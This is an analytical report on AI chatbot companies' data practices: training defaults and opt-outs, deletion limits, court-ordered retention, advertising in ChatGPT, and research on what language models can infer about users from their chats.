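| OpenAI, November 2026 | On by default | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training by default |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | User has to choose; the 2025 pop-up had the switch preset to "On" | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if training is on | Outside the consumer training terms |
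| Google, May 2026 | On by default | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years after human review | Usually no training (2025 finding) |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | On by default, except for under-18s, signed-out users and some countries | Privacy settings | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner | No training on work or school accounts |
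| Meta, May 2025 | On by default | No clear route | As long as Meta needs them | Usually no training (2025 finding) |

The information in Meta's row is the oldest and may understate the choice users have now. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026), a guide to opting out that Engadget published in September 2026, includes Meta AI. In 2024, Meta let only people in the EU opt out of having their data used to train its Llama model, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026).

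Anthropic made the largest change of 2025. Until then, it had trained on consumers' chats only if they explicitly agreed. In August it announced new terms and asked every existing user to decide whether to allow training by 28 September, a deadline it later moved to 8 October. Anyone who had not decided by then had to do so before using Claude again. Users who allowed training also agreed to let the company keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

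Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new training setting as "giving users the choice". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, called the change a move from opt-in to opt-out. These descriptions could both be right because of how the pop-up was designed. According to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, it had a large black "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print below, a switch for training that was already set to "On". Anthropic therefore asked everybody, but users who pressed "Accept" without reading further had answered yes. Anthropic could have avoided suggesting an answer by offering two options with neither preselected.

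OpenAI's main switch lets a user refuse training and still keep her chat history. With Google, turning off Keep Activity to refuse training also stops the company from saving new chats for longer than 72 hours. Even with the setting off, Google uses human reviewers to help protect its users and the public, and the setting doesn't affect its use of chats to create anonymised data. Google does require a user to opt in before it trains on recordings of her voice or on video and screens shared in live conversations.

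OpenAI's switch has several exceptions. Voice conversations and the working material that programmers give to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have separate controls. In sessions under a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI may train on what people type even if they have switched training off. Anthropic has a similar exception for chats that its safety systems flag, which it may use to train the models that detect harmful content, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* These exceptions have sensible purposes, but they mean that nobody can opt out of all training with one click.

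King and colleagues also object to the name of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it appeals to guilt. The name is accurate, since the training does improve a model that everyone uses. "Train on my chats" would be equally accurate and would make clear what people were agreeing to.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported in November that enterprise customers of Anthropic's strongest models had gained the option to keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

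### What deletion undoes

Suppose the mattress buyer has second thoughts in the fourth week, switches off training and deletes her three conversations. They disappear from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, but there may be other copies.

Switching off training affects only what happens afterwards. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations but makes no such promise about old ones. Anthropic also stops using a person's stored chats in future training. The buyer's thumbs up for the mattress answer still overrides her setting for that conversation, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations for five years. If she had uploaded her budget as a file instead of pasting it in, ChatGPT might also have saved the file to her library, where it would remain after she deleted the chat.

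Her deletion also does not remove any copy that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and detached from her account. Similarly, Google stores chats that human reviewers have read separately from the user's account for up to three years, and does not delete them when she deletes her activity. Detaching a chat from her name protects her from whoever reads it, but the company then no longer treats the chat as hers to delete.

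Finally, the chats may already have influenced a model. Anthropic acknowledges that a person's data will remain in training runs already started and in models already trained. Because nobody can easily separate one person's influence on a model from everyone else's, Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that AI developers very probably fail to respect the European rights to withdraw consent and to have data deleted.

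Regulators can undo training by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered three companies, none of them a large chatbot developer, to delete personal information and the algorithms they had built with it. This penalty is plausible for a small company's face recognition system, but regulators are unlikely to make OpenAI delete ChatGPT because one user has changed her mind about sharing her data.

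Researchers are also designing models that would make this unnecessary. King and colleagues cite work at the Allen Institute for AI on language models that let data owners decide when their data are active in the model. They also note that Apple does not train on its users' data. Both examples support Zuboff's view that using people's data this way is a business choice, not a requirement of the technology. However, neither shows that a company could match the best assistants without using chats.

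### When a court or another company decides

In 2025 many people lost control over chats they had deleted because OpenAI had to keep them as possible evidence in a lawsuit, not for training. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked a court to make the company keep users' chats. In May, as *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* recounts, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats users had asked it to delete.

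The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). If a user deleted a conversation that June, it disappeared from her history, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some data from April to September, but no longer held any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld another order, which required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations.

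Zuboff describes a right that passes from the user to the firm. Here a court overruled both, though the users were not parties to the case. Courts can also demand bank statements and medical records, so this is not unique to AI. But the preservation order could only matter because OpenAI stores consumers' chats. It did not affect business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from keeping their prompts and answers. A developer that stores conversations therefore exposes them to court orders, whatever it has promised its users.

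Other companies may learn about users through trackers, pieces of code on a website that report visitors' activity to someone else. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites research, including work by Jazlan and colleagues (2026), for the finding that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share consumer data directly with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

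The developers' assurances may be true despite this finding. OpenAI states that it does not sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats that the company does not sell data and that Claude has no ads. A tracker could report to Meta that a certain browser opened an assistant's website without sending any of the chats. But a person who accepts OpenAI's terms and switches off training has hardly decided that TikTok may know she uses a chatbot. She probably expects this less than any other use of her data discussed here, and the training switch does not prevent it.

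### Where the law gives users a say

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and consent is only one of several. According to its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI relies on its contract with users when it answers their questions, on consent when it personalises their ads, and on "legitimate interests", its own and society's, when it trains its models. This last basis lets a company use personal data without asking for consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate purpose and people's own interests do not outweigh that purpose.

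So Europeans don't have to agree before OpenAI trains on their chats. They have a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can also ask the company to erase their data, with limits like those that apply to the mattress buyer. When ChatGPT makes a false claim about a person, OpenAI considers correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", which suggests that it cannot always comply.

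A German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, considered the same legal basis in May 2025, when a consumer organisation asked it to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused in urgent proceedings. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, and gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The ruling offers weaker support for training on chats, because people who post in public expect strangers to read their posts, while the mattress buyer was not publishing anything when she described her nights.

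In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object. This would confirm that developers don't have to ask users first, but a company could no longer reject an objection by claiming compelling grounds to continue.

In practice, a European who objects to training gets much the same result as an American who uses OpenAI's switch. However, OpenAI can remove the switch but not the European's right to object. For someone who worries about domination, as Pettit does, this difference matters even if OpenAI never considers removing the switch. Europeans have also gained some outside scrutiny of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to independent audits and requires OpenAI to give researchers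 access to data, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain.

American users have weaker legal protection. California's act is the strongest of the twenty or so state privacy laws that King and colleagues count. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, to limit the use and disclosure of sensitive details, and to opt out of having their data sold or shared, but it doesn't prohibit the collection of personal data. A company that trains its own model on its own users' chats is not obviously selling or sharing them, so the right to opt out may not help. King and colleagues recommend a federal privacy law and a requirement that developers ask users before training on their chats.

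### Do people know and use their options?

Rights and settings give people control only if they use them, and there is some evidence that few do. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 requests to delete data, 1,633,986 to see it and 76,626 to correct it, received from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI turned down fewer than 2% of the deletion requests and responded to each kind of request in less than 72 hours on average.

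So the procedure works quickly for those who use it. But the deletion requests come to roughly one for every thousand of the 700 million or so weekly users ChatGPT had by August 2025. The true rate for 2024 was probably somewhat higher, because there were fewer users then. These figures also leave out people who only switched off training, whose number would matter most for Zuboff's first step.

A low number could mean that people don't know about their options, don't care, or are content with the exchange. King and colleagues lean towards the power of defaults, citing the general finding that most people leave settings as they are, particularly when a setting has no visible effect on the product. ChatGPT's training setting has no visible effect, because ChatGPT answers in the same way whether or not OpenAI trains on the conversation. But people in the experiment on imaginary subscriptions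 would have paid about $3 a month to keep their chats out of training, and OpenAI lets users opt out for free. Anyone who has that preference and leaves training switched on has probably not heard of the setting or never got round to changing it.

People can also misjudge what they are giving up, because they see their messages but not what someone could conclude from them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users some of these conclusions. Participants exported their chat histories, and a program extracted facts from their messages, drew conclusions the users had never stated, and scored each one for confidence and sensitivity. Participants could trace every conclusion back to the messages behind it. In the researchers' illustration, a woman wants help with a note asking her manager for sick leave and mentions that she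 can still send a client some work that evening. The program concludes, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

Participants rated 215 such conclusions from their own histories. They were generally curious and interested rather than distressed, though most found at least one that made them uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable conclusions were wrong or distorted. Others were right, but the person wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Even participants who described themselves as very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the company behind the assistant drawing and using such conclusions, but they were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps getting them.

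This is a difficulty for Zuboff's argument, since these people saw something like their own behavioural surplus and mostly found it interesting. But there were only eighteen participants, and people willing to upload their whole chat history to a research tool are probably less anxious about privacy than average. The conclusions also came from the researchers' program, so the participants did not learn what OpenAI itself infers or stores. Still, their reactions fit the idea that people care less about whether a company knows something than about who else finds out and what they do with it.

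Monteiro and colleagues also identify a gap in the controls that companies offer. They distinguish memory from inference, meaning conclusions that go beyond what a person has typed. The mattress buyer can delete a saved memory that she has $400 to spare, but not the conclusion that she is anxious about money if the system draws it again from her conversations each time. ChatGPT shows her a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may be incomplete and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

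### Does "taken without asking" fit?

The phrase could mean that a company never asks its users, or that it gives them no way to refuse. Zuboff's examples, such as Street View, mostly involve both. AI developers usually do only one of these, and their practices vary a good deal.

Meta fits Zuboff's description of dispossession most closely. In May 2025, it trained on chats by default, offered no clear way to opt out, and kept data for as long as it considered necessary. James's guide suggests that users now have a workable way to opt out. If so, the description fits Meta less well than it did, but Meta was still slower than its competitors to offer this outside Europe.

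For OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, "taken unless you object" is more accurate. All three start training on users' conversations without asking, but let users stop it later. Microsoft does best, since it leaves out teenagers, removes identifying details, and has separate controls for training, personalisation and ads. Google does worst, because users who refuse training lose their saved chats and people may still read their conversations. The problem with OpenAI is its many exceptions, especially the rating buttons, since few people would suspect that a thumbs up overrides their decision about training.

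The charge that Anthropic doesn't ask users is false of its current consumer terms. A fairer complaint is that when it asked in 2025, it made agreeing much easier than refusing, after years of treating no response as a refusal.

The charge must also account for what users still control. The mattress buyer typed every message, and she can refuse future training and delete her chats from her account. But she cannot remove what a model has already learned from them, and she had no say in whether a court could order OpenAI to keep them. Once her chats have been used in training, being able to refuse is a poor substitute for having been asked first.

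Developers can ask for permission before training on conversations, as they already do with business customers. OpenAI trains on what employees type into a company's ChatGPT account only if the company opts in, but it can train on what the same employees type into free accounts at home unless they opt out. The technology is the same. The difference is that a business reads its contract and can take its money elsewhere, while a person with a free account usually doesn't read the terms or have any payments to withdraw.

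## Who pays the developer, and what the data are then used for

Zuboff's second step depends on who pays for free accounts, because behavioural data become surplus when a firm diverts them from improving the service to some other profitable use. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing power. Until February 2026, its paying customers in effect covered the cost of free accounts.

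On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. By the end of August, it was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

OpenAI's ad revenue is still small, about a twentieth of the company's total 2025 revenue. But EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* reports that OpenAI projects $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, five times its total 2025 revenue. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to make more use of its users' conversations.

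### How an ad gets under an answer

When the mattress buyer asks her question in week three, separate systems write the answer and pick the ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model also reads the chat and nominates candidate ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that this model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. The ads then compete in an auction.

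OpenAI says the ranking depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other things. It gives no formula, but when advertisers pay per click, a common rule is to multiply each bid by the chance of a click. The invented figures below show what the buyer's $400 budget could be worth under that rule.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click, budget unknown | Expected income per view | Chance of a click, budget known | Expected income per view |
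|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury mattress | $4 | 1% | 4 cents | 0.5% | 2 cents |
| Cheap mattress | $2 | 1.5% | 3 cents | 2.5% | 5 cents |
| Mattress on monthly payments | $6 | 0.5% | 3 cents | 1.5% | 9 cents |

Without data on her budget, the system ranks the luxury mattress first. With that data, the cheap mattress she can afford moves ahead of the luxury one, but the seller offering monthly payments ranks above both, and the view is worth more than twice as much to OpenAI. Relevance might count for more in OpenAI's real ranking than in this example, and the buyer can ignore any of these ads. But the example shows why a record of someone's circumstances is worth money even when no advertiser sees it.

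### Three conversations, one ad

In week one the buyer sees no ad, because OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. That list does not include money, and some financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, so an ad for one of them could in principle appear below the household budget she pasted in during week two.

The mattress ad in week three can draw on chats from earlier weeks only if she has both ad personalisation and the use of past chats switched on. With personalisation on, OpenAI can also use replies that ChatGPT has adapted to her. If ChatGPT writes that a certain mattress fits her $400 limit, her budget is then part of the current conversation without her typing it again.

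If she turns personalisation off, her other chats and her history with ads are no longer used to choose the ads she sees, but the current chat still is. In that chat she has described how she sleeps and where it hurts, which is most of what a mattress company would want to know.

To avoid ads altogether, she can use a Temporary Chat, pay for Plus or Pro, or choose an ad-free version of the free plan, which allows fewer messages a day and drops some tools, including image generation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind* points out that most reports missed this last option, which is under the ad controls, and that Go subscribers must return to the free plan to use it.

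### What advertisers get and what they send

Advertisers see only totals, so most of the personal information in this arrangement goes from advertisers to OpenAI. An advertiser can put OpenAI's pixel, a small piece of tracking code, on its website. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI is preparing conversion-focused ads for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also encourages companies to connect their internal systems, so that they can send it data on what customers did.

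If the buyer taps the ad and orders the mattress, the shop can report the sale to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), the company collects this information because advertisers want to know what their money achieved and because "stronger signals" help it match ads to people. Neither use improves the assistant's advice about mattresses.

Advertisers first paid OpenAI for views. In May it let them pay for clicks, and by August it could optimise campaigns for "conversions", meaning purchases, sign-ups and other results the advertiser wants. Most campaigns are now based on clicks or conversions. In Zuboff's terms, OpenAI is selling better forecasts of what people will do, and it earns more when they do it.

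This doesn't show that the ads change what people do. The company reports that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but some of those customers might have bought anyway. The mattress buyer would count as a success for the advertiser, even though she had decided to buy a mattress before she saw the ad.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a newer ad format, Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. A user who clicks an ad can start a chat with an agent that a business sponsors. If she asks a mattress company's agent whether the bed suits a bad back, she is consulting the seller, and under OpenAI's rule for messages to advertisers, the advertiser sees whatever she sends it directly. This is the nearest thing in ChatGPT to the market for intentions that Chaudhary and Penn predicted. An important difference from their example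 is that the user knows, or can know, that she has left her own assistant for someone else's.

### Europe gets ads without profiles

OpenAI extended ads to 31 European countries on 24 August. Ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland were not personalised at launch, and OpenAI still listed personalised ads as unavailable there in late October. Someone in Germany shopping for a mattress would see an ad based on her current conversation, rough location and language, but not on her earlier conversations about money.

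Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* explains why OpenAI plans to ask for consent before it goes further. Meta first argued that behavioural advertising was part of its contract with users, and regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then claimed a legitimate interest, which European authorities also rejected, and it ended up having to ask users for consent.

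OpenAI's European privacy policy already lets it use more data if users agree, including their ad history and information from advertisers, such as what they bought after a click. Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people on the basic plans could feel pressured to pay to avoid ads. The ad-free version of the free plan only partly answers that objection, because it gives users fewer messages and features. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) noted at launch that nobody yet knew how regulators would treat ads in chatbots.

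### What OpenAI has promised, and what has moved

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised in January that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and this central promise has not changed. The design gives it some support because advertisers cannot rank or alter replies. ChatGPT also does not receive the ad below its answer unless the user shares it, so it cannot tailor the answer to that ad.

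But a developer could favour a product in other ways, for example through training. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* cites the writer Alberto Romano's point that users have no access to training data or fine-tuning, so they cannot check whether a company has tweaked the answers. Ad labels don't help, because they identify only what OpenAI admits is advertising. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI tilts its answers.

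The terms around that promise have changed a good deal in less than a year:

- In January OpenAI planned to test ads based on the current conversation. By launch in February, past chats and earlier responses to ads also counted.
- In February, when several ads fitted, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant one first. It now considers bids as well.
- The ban on ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health" became a ban near sensitive topics including "personal health", which is narrower.
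- Ads first appeared only below answers. Since October OpenAI has also tested them while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August. Nobody outside the company had to approve them, though not every change was for the worse, and a company testing a new product will naturally revise its rules. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026), a writer on search and media, already expected such changes the day after the American test began. He thought the launch resembled those of Google and Facebook, with modest ads and reassuring pledges. He also noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to reach users, which he considered a large loophole.

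OpenAI states that Plus and Pro currently have no ads, but its lasting commitment is to offer some way to avoid ads, including "a paid tier that's ad-free". It could add ads to Plus without breaking that commitment.

### Why Zoë Hitzig resigned

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the American test of ads in ChatGPT began. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her resignation in a New York Times opinion piece with a headline accusing OpenAI of repeating Facebook's mistakes.

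The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports Hitzig's argument that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She argues that using this archive for advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation, and she doubts that OpenAI will keep its own promises once its revenue depends on breaking them. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run and ads bring in money.

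This is a stronger argument than the claim that OpenAI stole the archive. Users supplied it willingly, but ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, and many would have expected that to continue. Someone who described a divorce to ChatGPT in 2024, for example, had no reason to think about advertisers. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called ads a "last resort" two years earlier. OpenAI's description of personalised ads sets no earliest date for the past chats it may use.

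In January, OpenAI defended ads in ChatGPT by arguing that they let people who cannot pay use better models with fewer limits. It said that who gets powerful AI will decide whether the technology widens opportunity or reinforces existing divides. It has also committed to putting users' trust ahead of revenue and to not optimising for time spent in ChatGPT. In March, an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had not affected the company's measures of trust and that few users dismissed them.

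Hitzig accepts the aim of access. Tangermann quotes her as wanting structures that "avoid excluding people from these tools and potentially manipulating them as consumers". So the two sides disagree about whether a company can be relied on to hold back when it profits from using what it knows about its users. Trust scores cannot settle that, because they come from OpenAI and a user whom an ad had skilfully manipulated would probably still trust the product. At the end of August OpenAI reported that its measures of trust had remained strong, but ads were then less than seven months old, and Hitzig's prediction concerns what happens after years of growing dependence on them.

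### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta had gone further two months before OpenAI's launch, when it began using people's chats with its AI to help choose the posts and ads they see in its other products. Someone who chats about hiking and sees an ad for boots on Instagram three days later is less able to tell why the ad is there than someone who sees an ad under the answer to her question. Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, and its assistant gives it another source of information for that business.

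Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising but does not use Gemini chats to show ads. It can afford to wait before doing so. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI, unlike its biggest rivals, has no other business to offset the costs of its assistant, and that Google is also experimenting with ads in chatbots. Google has promised to announce any change, but that promise gives users no way to block it.

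Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude and earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. It argued in February 2026 that an assistant should work only for the user, and that advertising would give it a second motive whenever someone mentioned a problem that a product might solve. The mattress buyer's first question, about waking at night, is an example. The argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic sells no ads, so it also gains by telling customers that ads are dangerous, and subscriptions create other temptations, such as keeping people dependent enough to renew.

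### Which uses count as surplus?

Matching chats to ads clearly meets Zuboff's test for surplus, because OpenAI can answer a question without using the chat for advertising, as it does for Plus subscribers. OpenAI describes ads as a way to discover useful products, so one might count a relevant ad as part of the service, but answering the question does not depend on it.

A better reply is that ads pay for the free service. That matters to whether the buyer got a fair deal, but OpenAI still used her words to serve someone who wanted to sell her something. Google's ads also paid for free search, yet Zuboff counted the data behind them as surplus.

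By the same test, training to improve the assistant is reinvestment, because the people who supplied the data get a better product. It is disputed whether this still holds when a developer trains a model on consumers' chats and then sells it to other firms. Businesses that buy access from OpenAI benefit from consumer feedback such as the mattress buyer's thumbs up, while their own conversations are not used for training by default.

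Zuboff's definition does not make clear whether these data are surplus. If surplus means data that a firm does not use to improve its product, they are not, since the same training improves the free assistant. If it means value that does not return to the people who created it, some of the value is surplus, because the income from businesses goes to the developer. Her account of early Google, where users got back everything their data had produced, favours the second meaning.

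An insurer that buys the model to draft letters learns nothing about the mattress buyer and gets no forecast of what she will do. She may have a claim to a share of the proceeds because she contributed to a profitable product, but the sale gives nobody power over her. The exception would be a firm that bought the model to persuade people like her to buy things, since her conversations might have helped make the model more persuasive.

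Sorted by who pays, the uses look like this:

| Who pays | Example | Use of chats beyond the service | Surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, on other products | Meta AI | Choosing ads in Meta's feeds | Yes, most clearly |
| Advertisers, in the assistant | ChatGPT Free and Go | Choosing ads below answers, with or without a profile | Yes |
| Subscribers | ChatGPT Plus and Pro, paid Claude plans | None for advertising; training, subject to the user's settings | No, so far as training improves what they use |
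| Businesses that buy the model | OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to companies | Training on consumers' chats | Disputed |
| The developer's other businesses | Gemini | Training, but no ads from chats | No, unless Google changes its policy |

Even within ChatGPT, the same question about a mattress becomes surplus, in Zuboff's sense, on a free account with ads but not on a Plus account. Paying does not always prevent this, since Go subscribers pay $8 a month and still supply material for ads.

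## What conversations reveal, and how that returns to the user

OpenAI can charge more for ads that draw on the mattress buyer's earlier chats only if those chats help it predict what she will do. Zuboff's third step depends on this being true. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested part of that assumption by collecting or simulating people's conversations and checking what a program could work out from them.

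### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (low emotional stability). For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people, who also took a standard personality test. They trained a small language model to sort people into one of three groups on each trait from their chats alone.

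Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the program was right 61% of the time at its best. Random guessing among three groups is right a third of the time, but if most people fall into one group, always guessing that group does better. The improvement over a baseline is therefore more informative. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was a third, accuracy was about 48%.

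Longer histories gave better results, and conscientiousness was hard to infer. The news reports differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism.

A chatbot can infer personality more accurately when it is instructed to draw it out. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared a chatbot's inferred scores with people's own test results. The average correlation was about 0.44 when the researchers had told the chatbot to draw out users' personalities, and about 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The inferred scores therefore explained about 19% of the differences between people's test results in the first case and just over 1% in the second.

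Reserve is especially hard to detect because it shows mostly in what people leave out. None of the models in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) could tell from interviews whether a person was reserved, and the best correlation was 0.05. *FACET* (2026) used interviews in which people aged 55 to 64 told their life stories. Its method explained about a third of the differences in openness but did poorly on agreeableness and neuroticism, and the paper warned against using it for hiring or psychological profiling. Agreeableness was one of the easiest traits to infer in one study and one of the hardest in another, so no single personality profile deserves much trust.

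### Age, gender, country and vote

Simple facts about people are easier to infer. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which a program detected the user stating their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

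The table gives their results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine how often the program's guesses are right with the share of each group's members it finds.

| Fact | Always naming the commonest group | Simpler statistical program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the language model identified a person's country or gender correctly, it had usually reached that answer after reading the first 5% of their messages. This is partly unsurprising, because Brazilians were mostly identifiable by their use of Portuguese. The model was barely better than the simpler program at identifying age, and it did not correctly classify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

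The model's explanations of its guesses relied heavily on stereotypes. It associated technical questions with men and fluent English with Americans. It therefore correctly identified only half of the women and wrongly placed about half of the Pakistanis abroad, often in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella chose an open model so they could run it themselves, and they accept that the strongest commercial models might infer more.

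A subgroup of 212 Indian users also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Of the six facts tested, ChatGPT logs were the best source for age, education and 2024 vote, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Chaudhary may be right that people confide far more intimate things in conversation than in other online records, but a developer with only the chats would not know these users much better than a search company does.

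### A conversation about distress

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated chats, because real ones are hard to study without knowing the truth about the person. Claude played 240 real people based on their profiles from a US government health survey, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default. A GPT model played the chatbot without seeing the profiles. A GPT model then tried to infer 21 facts about the person from each conversation, with up to three guesses per fact.

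The model had grounds to guess roughly nine of the facts in an average conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. An average conversation therefore exposed about seven facts. The most revealing one exposed 11 counting only first guesses, or 15 counting any of the model's three guesses. From that conversation, the model inferred a profile of a 43-year-old woman who worked in medicine, lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year.

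It is lenient to count the model as right if any of its three guesses is correct. The survey's distress scale, for example, has only three levels, so three guesses can cover all of them. On its first guess, the model was right about education in 58% of the cases where it tried, about the person's industry in 57%, and about how often they got emotional support in only 40%.

Wang and colleagues checked the simulations against transcripts of real counselling sessions. The simulated users revealed about as many facts as the real clients, but different ones. They revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% of real sessions, and their age in 47%, compared with 88%. The results probably overstate how much people reveal about their mental health and understate how much they reveal about who they are. Users revealed only slightly more in longer conversations, so the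 mattress buyer's short exchange at 3:10 a.m. could already be informative.

### From traits to choices

None of this research followed people to see what they did next. The closest it came to predicting a choice was inferring the Indian users' vote, which they had already cast, and the F1 score was only 0.52, compared with 0.78 for education. Zuboff's prediction products forecast behaviour, and someone's age or extraversion is at best a clue to what they will do.

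A weak clue about a user can still be worth money to an advertiser. Suppose 2% of all users will buy a mattress this month, and a program labels some users "sleeps badly", of whom 4% will buy one. The label is nearly useless for predicting what any one person will do, because 96 in 100 labelled users won't buy a mattress. But an advertiser who pays for each view would reach twice as many buyers for the same money by showing ads only to labelled users. This fits the assessment Desmarais reports from Cögendez and colleagues, who thought the risk to individuals quite small but saw major risks at large scale, such as political manipulation.

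The mattress buyer asked which mattress to buy, so OpenAI didn't have to rely on such clues. A stated plan probably predicts a purchase much better than any trait inferred from the way she writes. So the strongest case for step 3 is that people tell assistants what they intend, and the personality studies add little to it. Advertisers report sales to OpenAI, so it could measure how well conversations predict purchases, but outside researchers have no comparable records.

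### How well users guess

People who know what others can infer from their words can at least decide whether to say them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 American adults to read four short comments each and rate how likely a language model was to infer each of eight facts about the writer. A model could infer exactly one of these facts from each comment. Participants spotted it 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random answers.

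Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). In one comment, the writer mentioned winning more respect from people after turning 30 while "driving them around", from which a model inferred that the writer drove a taxi. Only 8% of participants spotted all four facts, and people who used chatbots daily did no better than the others. Participants also often thought that a model could infer something when it couldn't.

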